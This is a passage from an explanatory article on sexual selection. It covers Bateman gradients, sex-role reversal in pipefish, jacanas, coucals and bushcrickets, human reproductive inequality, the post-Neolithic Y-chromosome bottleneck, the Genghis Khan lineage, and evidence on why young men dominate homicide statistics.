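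This is because of how the model calculates the number of offspring. Without sperm competition, each mating produces as many young as there are usable sperm or available eggs, whichever is fewer. With average values for a bird like the junglefowl, a male still supplies his eighth mate with more than 80,000 usable sperm for about a dozen eggs. They would therefore have twice as many young if she had twice as many eggs, but extra sperm would make no difference.

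Confounding can also hide a benefit of having more mates. In some species, dominant males win many mates but transfer less sperm to each, so they may have no more young than males with fewer mates. Biologists can adjust statistically for such traits if they have measured them. They can also record the order in which a male mated with each female and how many young he had with her. If males who go on to have eight mates already have unusually many young with the first, something besides the number of mates is helping them. The most direct test is to assign the number of mates experimentally, but few researchers have done that.

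An experiment on sex ratios shows why the different measures should not be used interchangeably. In *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection*, McDonald, Edmunds and colleagues (2025) kept fruit flies in 82 groups of eight, with either six males and two females, four of each, or three males and five females. Unlike Bateman, the team watched the flies for four hours a day over three days and recorded every mating. One male in each group carried an eye mutation that let the researchers recognise his daughters.

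Males had more unequal reproductive success when they outnumbered females, as biologists have long expected, but the male Bateman gradient did not change with the sex ratio. McDonald and colleagues then reassigned the observed matings to random flies 10,000 times and found that chance could explain the greater inequality. Under the formula for random mating, the expected *I*<sub>s</sub> for ten matings is 0.5 among six males but only 0.2 among three. Researchers who use a surplus of males as a measure of sexual selection may therefore be measuring chance differences in mating success.

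### The argument over what causes the difference

Some critics want to replace the theory rather than improve the measurements. The evolutionary biologist Joan Roughgarden argues that biologists pay too much attention to winning mates and too little to raising young. She sees much reproductive behaviour as cooperation and bargaining over help, food and protection. She calls her alternative social selection, although other biologists use that term for competition over any resource.

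*Explaining sex*, which contrasts social with sexual selection, describes a five-year study of lark buntings, a songbird of the North American prairies. The male traits linked to reproductive success changed from year to year, and selection on a single trait sometimes reversed direction. Females seemed to choose males whose traits predicted how many young the females would fledge, rather than how many the males would sire. These findings are a serious problem for the idea that steady female preferences produced male ornaments, but a weaker objection to Bateman, because males could gain from extra mates every year even if a different kind of male won them each time.

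Other critics, including Gowaty, have proposed models in which chance and circumstances, such as how often animals meet and how long they survive, produce the behavioural differences between the sexes. Janicke and colleagues answer that chance and circumstances alone would not make sexual selection consistently stronger in males. Their results do count against the strongest version of the critics' view. But they also claim that the difference must be rooted in anisogamy, which their data can't establish because every species in their sample has eggs and sperm. The better argument for anisogamy comes from the models of Lehtonen and of Henshaw, Jones and Schärer, in which a difference in gamete numbers is usually enough to give males the steeper gradient.

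Hoquet and colleagues, drawing on the primatologist Jeanne Altmann, also raise the possibility that females compete for better mates, or for whatever keeps their young alive, rather than for more mates. Comparing Bateman gradients would miss most of that competition.

In the animals that biologists have measured, males on average gain more offspring from each extra mate than females do, and the number of offspring varies more among males than among females. But in many species females gain about as much from each extra mate as males do, and in a few they gain more.

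## What happens in species where females compete for males?

In some pipefish, birds and insects, females compete for males more intensely than males compete for females. Biologists call this sex-role reversal, and Lipshutz (2020) notes that it usually, but not always, occurs where females have several mates and males provide all the parental care. The females still produce eggs and the males sperm, so gamete size is not reversed. If competition came from something fixed about being male, males should do the fighting in these species too, but if it depends on which sex is harder to find as a mate, females should fight wherever males are scarce.

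### Males that carry the young

In the broad-nosed pipefish, *Syngnathus typhle*, the female lays her eggs in a pouch on the male's belly, where he fertilises them and carries the embryos for several weeks. Females can produce far more eggs than the males have room for, unless males are in surplus.

Jones, Rosenqvist and colleagues (2000), in *The Bateman gradient and the cause of sexual selection*, put eight unmated pipefish in each of 27 barrels for about three days. Nine barrels held two males and six females, nine held four of each, and nine held six males and two females. The team then used DNA to identify the mothers of the embryos in each male's pouch. Where males did not outnumber females, the average numbers of young were:

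| Number of mates | Males' young | Females' young |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.3 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 54.7 | None had four mates |

Males that mated had about fifty young each, however many mates they had, because one or two females could fill a male's pouch. The Bateman gradient was 24.1 young per additional mate for females and 12.1 for males. Nearly all of the male gradient came from six males that were willing to mate but failed to. The female gradient is less certain than it looks, since only three females had three mates. Females with two mates also had slightly more young per mate than females with one, perhaps because males preferred the more fertile females.

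In the barrels with six males and two females, the gradient was 20.5 for males and 14.5 for females, a difference that could be due to chance. Two females may not have had enough eggs to fill six males' pouches. A surplus of males was therefore enough to remove the females' steeper gradient, although this result is based on only 12 females.

Lehtonen, Parker and Whittington (2024), in *The logic of conventional and reversed Bateman gradients*, modelled how limited room for carrying or incubating embryos can reverse these gradients. When pouch space rather than the supply of eggs limits reproduction, a female gains by finding more males.

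Male seahorses also carry the young, so Trivers and the biologist George Williams expected female seahorses to compete for them. But *Genetic evidence for extreme polyandry and extraordinary sex-role reversal in a pipefish* cites several studies in which seahorses were monogamous and did not appear to have reversed sex roles. Pregnancy makes males scarce only if females can produce eggs faster than males can carry them. If a female's next clutch is ready just as her partner gives birth, she has no eggs for a second male. Silva et al. (2010) point out that either sex may face the stronger sexual selection within the family that includes pipefish and seahorses.

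### Females with several mates

Jacanas are tropical shorebirds that live on floating plants. In *Experimental Induction of Infanticide in Female Wattled Jacanas*, Emlen, Demong and Emlen (1989) studied a population on the Chagres River in Panama, where each female defended an area covering the territories of one to three males. Sixteen of the 28 females had more than one mate. The females are larger than the males, who care for the eggs and chicks. In a closely related species, a male who starts incubating is unavailable to other females for almost three months if his chicks survive.

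A female who takes over a male with chicks could therefore breed sooner if she got rid of the chicks. Male lions and langur monkeys kill infants after taking over a group of females, and the usual explanation is that the mothers then become fertile sooner. To test whether female jacanas do the same, the team removed two females shortly before dusk. Neighbouring females moved in by early the next morning, and three of them soon divided the five males among themselves. Four of these males had been caring for nine chicks in total. Within 48 hours, seven of the chicks were dead, missing or driven away.

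One female searched the floating plants for 35 minutes while a male tried to lure her away from his two hidden chicks. She found them, killed one and badly injured the other. All three females were soliciting their new males within days, and the males mounted them. A female could save 16 to 48 days by not waiting for the chicks to grow up. The experiment was small and ended before any of the new pairs had eggs, but the attacks followed the takeovers so closely that the timing was probably not a coincidence.

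Black coucals, African relatives of the cuckoo, have a similar system. A female is about 70% larger than a male and defends a territory with up to five males, each of whom raises a clutch alone. *Androgen-armoured amazons* (Goymann, 2023) compares them with white-browed coucals, which live in the same Tanzanian grassland and eat similar prey. White-browed females are only 13% larger than males, and monogamous pairs defend the territory and raise young together. Living in that habitat is therefore not enough to make females compete for males.

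Doubtful paternity, which Queller gives as one reason mothers usually care for the young, does not explain the difference either. Male black coucals do all the caring even though other males father about 14% of the young, according to *Certainty of paternity in two coucal species with divergent sex roles*. Male white-browed coucals father almost all the young they raise, yet they share the care with females. Queller's argument may still be right about animals in general, but other influences clearly outweigh doubtful paternity here.

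### Insects that switch roles

Black and white-browed coucals differ in many ways besides their mating systems. Some Australian bushcrickets allow a cleaner comparison because which sex competes for mates changes within a single species. The male gives the female a packet of sperm with a large edible gift attached, and she eats the gift while the sperm enter her body.

In *Role-reversal in katydids*, Gwynne (1985) studied one such species, from the genus *Metaballus*, at several sites. At two sites, females competed for calling males, who preferred heavier females with more eggs. At another, males competed for females. At one of the sites where females competed, males had small reproductive glands, which suggests that conditions there limited how many mating gifts they could make.

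In another bushcricket, *Kawanaphila nartee*, the roles switch during a single spring. The insects first feed on kangaroo paws, whose flowers provide little pollen. A male must eat pollen for several days to produce a sperm packet and gift, which together make up about a fifth of his weight, so few males are ready to mate. Females sometimes grapple for the chance to climb onto a calling male, and males often reject them. When the pollen-rich grasstrees flower in October, more males become ready to mate. The males compete by calling, and the females become choosy. *Mating competition among females* (Pärssinen, Simmons and Kvarnemo, 2024) describes this switch, which happens within a few weeks as more males become available, without any change in the insects' genes or gametes.

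### When male care is not enough

Male care makes females compete for mates only if it keeps males from mating again. A male jacana with a brood cannot take another clutch, but a male stickleback can guard eggs from several females in one nest, so he can keep courting while he cares for them.

The adult sex ratio, the proportion of adults that are male, also matters. In 2013 András Liker and colleagues compared shorebird species and found that roles tended to be reversed where there was a surplus of adult males and conventional where there was a surplus of females. Extra males had the opposite effect in the pipefish experiment, where they removed the reversal, but that experiment lasted only three days, too little time for the amount of care males give to evolve. Over many generations, a surplus of males can change which parent stays with the young. Kokko and Jennions argued that a female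 who deserts will then soon find a new mate, while a male with many rivals may do better to stay.

When males care for the young, few may be available to mate even if they outnumber females. Suppose a marsh has 60 males and 40 females. A male spends 80 days caring for each brood, and a female spends ten days producing each clutch. If 48 males are caring for broods, about six females will be producing eggs at a time. That leaves 12 males and 34 females looking for mates, so the operational sex ratio is biased towards females despite the male-biased adult sex ratio.

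Some evidence from plovers fits this account. *Adult Sex Ratio as a Demographic Feedback* describes a population of Kentish plovers in Turkey with a large surplus of males, which matched experimental evidence that females there had better chances of finding a mate. *Demographic causes of adult sex ratio variation* used records of 6,119 birds from six shorebird populations and found that a single parent usually cared for the young where the adult sex ratio was skewed. The skew came largely from sex differences in the apparent survival of young birds, so it probably wasn't caused just by adults dying from the strain of fighting or caring for young. These are correlations, though, and parental care could also affect which young survive.

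### Competing without male levels of testosterone

Blood samples from wild birds have not supported early researchers' suspicion that females who compete for males would have more testosterone than the males do. In northern jacanas, Lipshutz and Rosvall's *Testosterone secretion varies in a sex- and stage-specific manner* reports average testosterone levels of 0.51 nanograms per millilitre in females, 0.54 in males incubating eggs and 5.26 in copulating males. The females weighed 156 grams on average, compared with 93 for the males, and their wing spurs, which jacanas use as weapons, were almost 50% longer.

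Females with more testosterone had longer spurs, but they did not respond more aggressively to a stuffed female and recordings of jacanas fighting. Incubating males responded more aggressively than females did. The males' aggression may have little to do with competition for mates, because the experiment in Panama showed that a strange female is a danger to a male's brood.

Females of these species might still have more testosterone than females of other species. Comparisons across birds had found no such pattern, but laboratories often get very different readings from identical samples, which could hide a small difference. Goymann therefore measured black and white-browed coucals in the same laboratory. Female black coucals had about 250 picograms per millilitre and female white-browed coucals about 120, both well below the levels in males. It is unclear which is cause and which is effect,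 because frequent mating might raise testosterone. With only two species, something other than the mating system could also explain the difference.

A female's brain may also respond more strongly to the testosterone she has. Testosterone acts partly through androgen receptors, and female black coucals produce more of these than males do in the nucleus taeniae, a brain region involved in aggression and sexual behaviour. *Neuroendocrine correlates of sex-role reversal in barred buttonquails* also suggests greater sensitivity in females of another role-reversed bird. In *Sex and breeding stage differences in neurogenomic profiles reflect hormone signaling*, Patton, Buck and colleagues (2026) found that the androgen receptor gene was more active in female northern jacanas than in males caring for young. They had expected gene activity in females' brains to resemble that of courting males more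 than that of caring males, but in one of the two brain regions they examined, females differed most from courting males.

Extra receptors do not prove that testosterone drives the females' aggression. In *Blocking androgen and estrogen action does not affect territorial behaviour*, Goymann, Muck and Schwabl gave wild female black coucals implants that blocked androgen receptors and stopped the body from converting testosterone into oestrogen. The treated females reacted to a stuffed intruder as aggressively as untreated ones and kept territories of similar size. Testosterone might still be necessary at the start of the breeding season, or act through a route that the implants did not block. In another experiment on female black coucals, progesterone implants reduced territorial aggression.

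The males' hormones have not simply reversed either. Male black coucals have about as much testosterone as male white-browed coucals, even though they have only one working testis and white-browed males have two. The biologist David Ligon thought that having one working testis might lower a male's testosterone and so make him a better father. But Goymann points out in *Honey, I shrunk one of my gonads!* that the remaining testis is enlarged and seems to make up for the missing one.

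### Mates, territory and food

Species in which females compete for males are strong evidence that fighting for mates depends on the mating system rather than on being male. They are weaker evidence that females fight only for mates, because gaining a male often brings other benefits.

In jacanas, competition for mates is hard to separate from competition for territory, because a female who takes over a male also takes over his territory. Emlen and colleagues thought mating was the better explanation for why females killed chicks, since the females turned to the males so quickly, but could not rule out that they did it partly to save the territory's resources for their own young. Luna and Lipshutz (2025) describe female jacanas as competing for both territories and mates. In *Sexually Different Parental Inputs in Pheasant-tailed Jacanas*, females with larger territories produced more young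 by having more mates.

Pärssinen and colleagues separated the effects of mating from those of food in *Kawanaphila nartee*. They gave females little pollen, as in early spring, and let each mate once and eat the male's food gift. Some females then did not mate again, while others mated once or twice more, either with the gift or without it. To keep a female from eating the gift, they confined her under a small dish for 80 minutes while the sperm entered her body.

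Females laid more eggs after extra matings even when they could not eat the males' food gifts. Eating the gifts raised the number further, though this effect only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.049). Females therefore seem to benefit from both the mating and the food. If sexual selection is defined as competition for gametes only, fighting for the food does not count as sexual selection, even though a female has to mate to get it.

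The time females took to mate again also suggests that hunger matters. After their second mating, females who had eaten the gift mated again an average of 8.8 days after meeting new males, compared with 3.9 days for those who had not. In an earlier experiment, females who missed the gift mated again sooner only if they were short of food, which makes it less likely that the delay comes from substances in the gift that make females less willing to mate.

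## How unequal has men's reproduction been?

Researchers cannot control how many mates people have, so they study human reproductive skew through censuses, parish registers and genealogies, and through DNA for prehistory. More than 80% of human societies allow polygyny, in which some men have several wives, and a few rulers have kept very large harems. But even in these societies, most men never have two wives at once. Human fathers also provide food, land and care for their children, which few other male mammals do.

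### Men and other male mammals

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) compared records of 80,223 people in 90 living and historical societies with data on 49 species of wild mammals, 12 of them primates. It used the multinomial index, or *M*, which adjusts the opportunity for selection (*I*) for luck and for differences in age, since a man of 25 has had less time to have children than a man of 60. *M* is zero if reproduction is as unequal as luck alone would make it, positive if it is more unequal and negative if it is more equal.

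On average, reproductive success was less unequal among men than among males of other mammal species, including other primates. Among women, it was about as unequal as among other female mammals. The sex difference was therefore small in humans, although men's reproductive success was still slightly more unequal than women's under every marriage system. Some other mammal species had equally small sex differences.

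The contrast is greatest between polygynous societies and polygynous animals. Men's skew in the 14 societies where polygyny was common was 0.59 lower than that of males in 41 polygynous species, on a scale that takes the square root of *M*. Women's skew was 0.20 higher than that of females in those species, though the margin of error just included zero. Ross and colleagues suggest that wives in these societies get unequal shares of land, livestock and other support, because some marry richer husbands and some husbands favour one wife over another. Even so, women's skew was slightly lower in polygynous societies than in societies that required monogamy.

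Ross and colleagues consider two explanations for the small sex difference. One is that children need a great deal from both parents. Suppose the number of children a wife can raise is proportional to the cattle she has. A man with twenty cattle who marries a second wife must give each wife ten, and the two will together raise no more children than the first would have raised alone. A bull elephant seal doesn't face this limit because he gives his pups only sperm. The other explanation is that laws and customs stop rich men from marrying as many women as they could support.

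The evidence for both explanations is mixed. Even societies that accept polygyny have much smaller sex differences in skew than polygynous animals, which favours the explanation based on care. But if fathers' property mattered enough to make people monogamous by itself, and was very unequally divided, both sexes should have very unequal numbers of children. That happens in mammals such as some cooperative breeders, where only the individuals with the most resources can raise young, but not in most human societies. Men's skew was not measurably lower where custom made monogamy compulsory, but in 19 societies with better data on marriage, it increased with the share of women who had co-wives. The broad categories of marriage may show little difference partly because polygyny often means either that few men ever have a second wife or that most men eventually get one. Neither pattern makes men's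 lifetime reproduction very unequal.

### From Finland to Mali

Societies differ widely around the average. Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009), in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, collected figures for 18 populations. The variance in men's number of children ranged from 0.79 times women's in Finland between 1745 and 1900 to 4.75 times women's among the Dogon of Mali. In the six monogamous populations, the ratio did not differ significantly from one.

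Some of the high ratios are misleading, because the men and women in a sample often did not have their children with each other. Dogon men in the sample averaged 6.1 children and women 3.2, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of each. Higher averages usually bring higher variances. Using *I*, which allows for the difference in averages, changes the ranking considerably:

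| Population | Marriage system | Mean children (men, women) | Men's variance ÷ women's | Men's *I* | Women's *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 3.4, 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Sweden, 1825–1896 | Monogamy | 2.1, 2.4 | 1.18 | 2.61 | 1.68 |
| Yanomamo, Venezuela | Polygyny | 3.7, 3.4 | 2.30 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Kipsigis, Kenya | Polygyny | 10.9, 6.6 | 4.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
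| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 6.4, 7.8 | 4.22 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 6.1, 3.2 | 4.75 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Dogon men are only about 1.3 times as unequal as Dogon women on this measure. (Brown and colleagues give an adjusted ratio of 2.47, which is the result of dividing by the mean instead of its square.) Men were most unequal in monogamous Sweden, where women were very unequal too. The samples differ in whether they count births or surviving children, and the Ache figures come from only 48 men and 25 women, so small differences in the table mean little. But some men can clearly leave many more children than others even in a society without polygyny.

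Extra wives may also matter less than years of marriage. *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman’s principles in a human population* used year-by-year marriage histories and found overall support for Bateman's principles. But among people who had been married for the same total time, men with more spouses had fewer children and women with more spouses had more. Brown and colleagues describe a similar pattern among the Pimbwe of Tanzania and suggest that a ban on hunting may have left men less able to support children by several women.

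Status increases men's reproductive success. In *Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) found that it did so mostly by raising fertility rather than by improving children's well-being, and that the effect did not differ significantly among foragers, herders and farmers.

### Seventeen mothers for every father?

The most dramatic evidence for reproductive inequality among men comes from the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son with few changes. Geneticists can count the mutations that separate two men's Y chromosomes and estimate when their most recent common ancestor in the male line lived. They can do the same for the female line using mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. If many lines, traced back, merge within a short period, only a few of the lines that existed then have survived.

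*A recent bottleneck of Y chromosome diversity coincides with a global change* (Karmin, Saag and colleagues, 2015) studied 456 Y chromosomes from around the world and found a bottleneck in their diversity within the last 10,000 years. Researchers usually date it to about 5,000 to 7,000 years ago, though estimates for individual regions range from 8,300 years ago in the Near East to 1,400 years ago in Siberia. Mitochondrial DNA showed no bottleneck. At the most extreme point, the effective population size of women was 17 times that of men, which popular accounts turned into 17 mothers for every father.

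Effective population size is not a head count. It is the size of an imaginary population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one, if every man in it had the same chance of fathering each boy in the next generation. For Y chromosomes in a population of steady size, where men average one son each, a useful approximation is

$$N_e\approx\frac{N}{V}$$

where *N* is the number of men and *V* is the variance in their number of sons. Luck alone gives a variance of about 1, so a thousand men would have an effective size of about a thousand. If the variance were 17, the effective size would be about 59, although there would still be a thousand men.

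A variance of 17 could arise if one man in 18 had 18 sons and the rest had none, which would be close to the popular story. But the approximation assumes that a man's number of sons is unrelated to his father's. When sons inherit their fathers' success, small advantages add up over the generations.

Suppose the thousand men belong to ten clans of a hundred, each with its own type of Y chromosome. Men in five of the clans average 1.2 sons and men in the other five average 0.8. This difference adds only 0.04 to the variance, so the formula gives an effective size of about 960. But if the difference lasts ten generations, the favoured five clans will have about 98% of the men. The chance that two randomly chosen men carry different types will fall from 90% to 81%, as fast as it would in a randomly breeding population of only about 90 men. This could happen without any man having a second wife,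 and with nearly as many men as women becoming parents in every generation.

The number 17 also depends on what was happening to women. In *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*, Guyon, Guez and colleagues (2024) read from Karmin and colleagues' graphs that men's effective size fell 2.4-fold in Siberia and 6.7-fold in Europe, with an average of 3.5. The ratio climbed much higher because women's effective size kept growing while men's fell.

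### War, clan growth or polygyny

Karmin and colleagues suggested that cultural changes had made men's reproductive success more unequal. Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018), in *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups*, proposed warfare between clans as the explanation. If related men live and fight together, a defeat can wipe out a whole branch of the paternal family tree. The victors often take in the losers' women, so the women's mitochondrial DNA survives.

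They tested the idea by simulating groups of men who fought one another over sixty generations, or about 1,500 years. Small groups lost a larger share of their men. After each round of deaths, the simulation restored the population to its original size, and when a group died out, the largest remaining group split in two. Many types of Y chromosome soon vanished and one or a few took over when each group had its own type, but few or none disappeared when every group had a mixture. War between groups with different types therefore reduced diversity even though the number of men stayed nearly constant across generations.

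This explanation fits the timing fairly well. Zeng and colleagues argue that clans became important when farming and herding gave people land and animals to defend, and that chiefdoms and states later suppressed feuds between clans. Y-chromosome diversity was recovering as states arose, even though wealth inequality kept growing. If rich men's extra children had caused the bottleneck, it should have become worse during this period.

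The weak point is the amount of killing. In some of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, 15% of men die in each generation. Guyon and colleagues note that this is among the highest rates archaeologists have found for any period. Burials give conflicting evidence about how violent the period was. Weapons become more common in graves in the Bronze Age, but the number of violent injuries does not rise, so the weapons may have been signs of rank.

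Guyon and colleagues simulated five villages with three clans each. Women moved between villages more than men, and children joined their father's clan. Some clans grew faster than others, at rates based on real clans in studies that did not mention war between them. A clan that grew beyond 150 people split, either at random or along family lines, so that brothers and close cousins stayed together. New clans inherited roughly the growth rate of the old one. After a hundred generations, men's effective size within villages had fallen as follows:

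| Simulation | Fall in men's effective size |
|---|---|
| Clans split at random, with war | 2.1-fold |
| Clans split at random, with unequal growth | 3.7-fold |
| Clans split along family lines, with war | 8-fold |
| Clans split along family lines, with unequal growth | 21-fold |
| Clans split along family lines, with both | 25-fold |

When clans split along family lines, each type of Y chromosome becomes concentrated in a few clans, so a type is more likely to disappear when a clan dies out. These large falls come from tracking diversity inside villages. When Guyon and colleagues instead reconstructed the past from the final generation's DNA, as Karmin and colleagues had done, the peaceful version with splitting along family lines gave only a 2.8-fold fall, though this is close to the real drop in several regions. When the population had already been growing for a hundred generations before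 the clans formed, women's effective population size reached about 19 times men's.

War is therefore unnecessary to explain the bottleneck, but it may still have contributed. In the simulations, men's effective population size fell 3.3-fold over twenty generations with war and unequal clan growth, compared with 1.4-fold with unequal growth alone. Ancient Y chromosomes from a series of dates in one place could show how fast the decline was. Without war, the simulated bottleneck also came too late unless the clans later stopped growing at unequal rates or people stopped organising themselves into clans.

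Polygyny is harder to rule out from the simulations alone. Guyon and colleagues modelled a society like the Kipsigis, where some men have up to 12 wives and 83% of women have co-wives, and found that men's effective population size fell about fourfold. They concluded that polygyny was probably not enough to explain the bottleneck, but by Karmin and colleagues' method, this fall is larger than the one from peaceful clan growth. A better objection is that the Kipsigis are among the most polygynous people in the world, and whole continents are unlikely to have resembled them. Family trees that geneticists have reconstructed from Neolithic and Bronze Age graves, mostly in Europe, also contain few half-siblings, who should be common where men have several wives. One tomb at Hazleton North, in England, is an exception.

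If sons of polygynous men also tended to have several wives, Y-chromosome diversity could fall much faster. It is hard to tell from Y-chromosome data how much of such a fall would be due to polygyny and how much to inherited success.

### The lineage of Genghis Khan

The best-known example of one man's supposed reproductive success is Genghis Khan, who founded the Mongol Empire in 1206. In 2003, the geneticist Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues described a group of very similar Y chromosomes across Asia, which they called the star cluster because its branches seemed to spread out from a single recent point. *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* says it is carried by about one in 200 of the world's men. Zerjal and colleagues thought it had arisen in Mongolia about a thousand years ago and that Genghis Khan and his male relatives had spread it.

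Even if they were right, he need not have fathered thousands of children. If each man in a paternal line has two surviving sons on average, the line grows from one man to more than 16 million in 24 generations, or about 700 years. An ordinary family could not have sustained that growth for so long, but a ruling dynasty with land and titles to hand down might have.

Doubts about the link grew as geneticists tested more people. The star cluster is most common among the Kerey, a Kazakh tribe where about 77% of men carry it, and *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* considers it unlikely that they inherited it from Genghis Khan. In 2004, archaeologists found five graves at Tavan Tolgoi in eastern Mongolia whose contents suggested a connection to the imperial family. McGill University reports that the men buried there did not carry the cluster. Their Y-chromosome type is now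 common in western Eurasia. According to *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family and Her Possible Kinship*, it could have come from Genghis Khan's own line, from local rulers who married into his clan, or from unrelated generals.

Ancient DNA from Kazakhstan further weakened the story in February 2026. Ayken Askapuli and colleagues analysed the remains of three men and a woman from mausoleums of the Golden Horde, the part of the empire ruled by descendants of Genghis Khan's eldest son, Jochi. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the men's Y chromosomes belonged to a branch of the cluster. This links the cluster to the Mongol elite, but not necessarily to Genghis Khan. The Independent's *New study challenges popular Genghis Khan narrative* (2026) reports that the common lineage probably appeared about a thousand years before his empire. By his time, many unrelated or distantly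 related men could have carried it, and the one in 200 includes their descendants too.

Folklore places Jochi in one of the mausoleums, but Hawks, in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde, and the Y chromosome*, warns against accepting the identity of the remains without question. Geneticists still have no DNA from Genghis Khan or his known close relatives (Live Science, *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed*), so nobody can say which Y chromosome he had.

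Other ancient DNA supports the idea that families passed down high rank. Among the Scythians, Iron Age nomads of the Eurasian steppe, people in elite graves were more closely related to elites at other sites than to lower-status people at their own, according to the Max Planck Society's *New genomic study uncovers family ties linking Scythian elite burials* (2026). This does not show that Scythian nobles had more children than other people, but if they did, their sons were well placed to do the same.

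### How much inequality does the theory need?

Selection can strengthen the desire for status even when men's reproduction is much less unequal than that of male elephant seals. Suppose men's *I* is 0.3, roughly the Dogon figure, and the correlation between desire for status and number of children is 0.2. Fathers, weighted by their number of children, will then want status more than the average man by 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11 standard deviations. If 30% of the variation in this desire is heritable, and mothers are under no such selection, the average desire will rise by about 0.016 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it would rise by one standard deviation in about sixty generations, or 1,500 years.

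The correlation and heritability here are only illustrative, and selection rarely pushes in one direction for so long. But the calculation suggests that the modest inequality in recorded societies could have been enough, provided that the men who most wanted status got it and had more children as a result. A more extreme version of the theory, in which most men had to win contests or die childless, would need far more inequality than Ross and colleagues found.

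The Y-chromosome bottleneck is weaker evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. In a clan that keeps growing because it has good land, a timid man benefits almost as much as an ambitious one, so there is little selection for ambition. If Zeng and colleagues are right about war, there may have been stronger selection on how men fought, but the clans could have been fighting over land and herds as well as women.

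Status can explain a difference between the sexes only if it also brought more extra children to men than to women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's study of 33 societies can't show whether it did, because they measured only men's status. They also found no significant difference between the effects of different kinds of status, so their results give no reason to think that men who dominated others had more children than men whom others admired.

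## Why are killers and risk-takers so often young men?

If men evolved to compete for status because the winners left more children, their competition should be most dangerous at the ages when they are looking for mates. In the 1980s the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly began testing this idea with police records of homicide. Killings are rare, but they are recorded more completely than milder aggression such as insults and shoves, because police hear about most of them.

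### Detroit, 1972

In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, Wilson and Daly (1985) reviewed the killings in Detroit in 1972. They expected violent risk-taking mainly from the age and sex that had faced the most intense reproductive competition in human evolution, and from people whose present circumstances suggested that they would fail to reproduce. Most of the killers and most of the victims were young, single, unemployed men who were not related to each other, according to a summary in *The Young Male Syndrome*, a later study of patients with head injuries. Wilson and Daly had named this pattern the "young male syndrome".

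Some of these men died in robberies, but Wilson and Daly write in *A Lifespan Perspective on Homicidal Violence* that when men kill unrelated men, even more of the cases are disputes over status or "face" that got out of hand. One man insults or jostles another, and neither will back down. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang had earlier attributed more than a third of the killings in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952 to quarrels of trivial origin, but such quarrels aren't trivial to men who stand to lose their reputation.

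Wilson and Daly compared the rates at which men of different ages killed unrelated men in Chicago, Canada, and England and Wales. At the peak age, the rate in Chicago was about thirty times that in England and Wales, but the curves had nearly the same shape, rising steeply in the late teens and falling more slowly through adulthood. The killers' median age was 24 in Chicago, 25 in England and Wales, and 26 in Canada.

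Some of the decline with age may come from changes in men's lives. In Detroit, having a job made no difference to how often teenagers killed, but at every later age unemployed men killed much more often than employed men. Married men also killed less often than single men, except among the very young. Within each of these groups, the rate of killing still varied greatly with age. Nobody had analysed work, marriage and fatherhood together, but Wilson and Daly doubted that doing so would eliminate the effect of age.

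Young men also take more risks when they have no opponent, as when driving. Wilson and Daly compared driver deaths per mile driven in the United States in 1970 by age and sex. Men had the higher death rate, and the gap was widest in the late teens and early twenties. Other studies had found that young male drivers underestimate the risks and overestimate their own skill, so they may die more often because they misjudge the danger, not because they are more willing to accept it.

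### When a risky bid pays

The evolutionary argument compares what a man can gain from a fight with what he can lose. If *p* is his chance of winning, *g* the number of extra children that a win would bring, *q* his chance of dying and *W* the number of children he would otherwise expect to have, selection favours fighting when

$$p\,g > q\,W$$

Suppose a fight gives a man a 30% chance of raising his standing, which would bring him half a child more on average, and a 10% chance of dying. The expected gain is 0.15 children. For a jobless bachelor who can expect only 0.5 children, the expected loss is 0.05, so the fight is worth the risk. For a man with land and a wife who can expect three, the expected loss is 0.3, so it isn't. Men don't consciously make this calculation, but Wilson and Daly claim that selection shaped their tempers to respond to their prospects roughly as if they did.

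The effect of age is harder to explain this way than the effect of poverty. A man of twenty has most of his reproductive life ahead of him, so he loses more by dying than a man of sixty does. On that ground alone, the older man should take more risks. The theory therefore works only if the gains from winning are much larger in youth. That is plausible, since a young man has usually not yet found a partner, and a reputation made at twenty can last for decades. But it is an extra assumption, and the homicide records do not test it separately.

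### Who kills whom

The sex difference extends beyond North American cities. Men commit about 95% of killings in which killer and victim are the same sex, according to *Substantial but Misunderstood Human Sexual Dimorphism Results Mainly From Sexual Selection*, and this share has been fairly stable across time and across societies that get their food in different ways.

Figures for all homicides, including those within families, are similar. *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (Global Issues, 2023) reports United Nations data in which men made up 90% of suspects. *Homicide and Gender*, from HEUNI, a crime research institute affiliated with the UN, reports that men make up an average of 95% of people convicted of homicide, with little variation between regions.

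Most homicide victims are male too. *Nearly five women and girls killed every hour by relatives or partners worldwide* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the UN's estimates for 2025. Women and girls were 19% of homicide victims, or about 78,000 people. Partners or relatives killed 60% of them, but 11% of the male victims. These figures imply that partners and relatives killed about 47,000 women and girls and 37,000 men and boys, while other people killed about 31,000 women and girls and almost 300,000 men and boys.

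Age matters less for victims than for killers. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* found that in the United States in 2023, the homicide death rate was highest at ages 20 to 24 for males and in the first year of life for females. But in Hungarian and Australian records cited in *The Young Male Syndrome*, only the offenders were concentrated among young adults. So although young men in Detroit mostly killed other young men, this is not true everywhere.

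### How a modest difference becomes a large one

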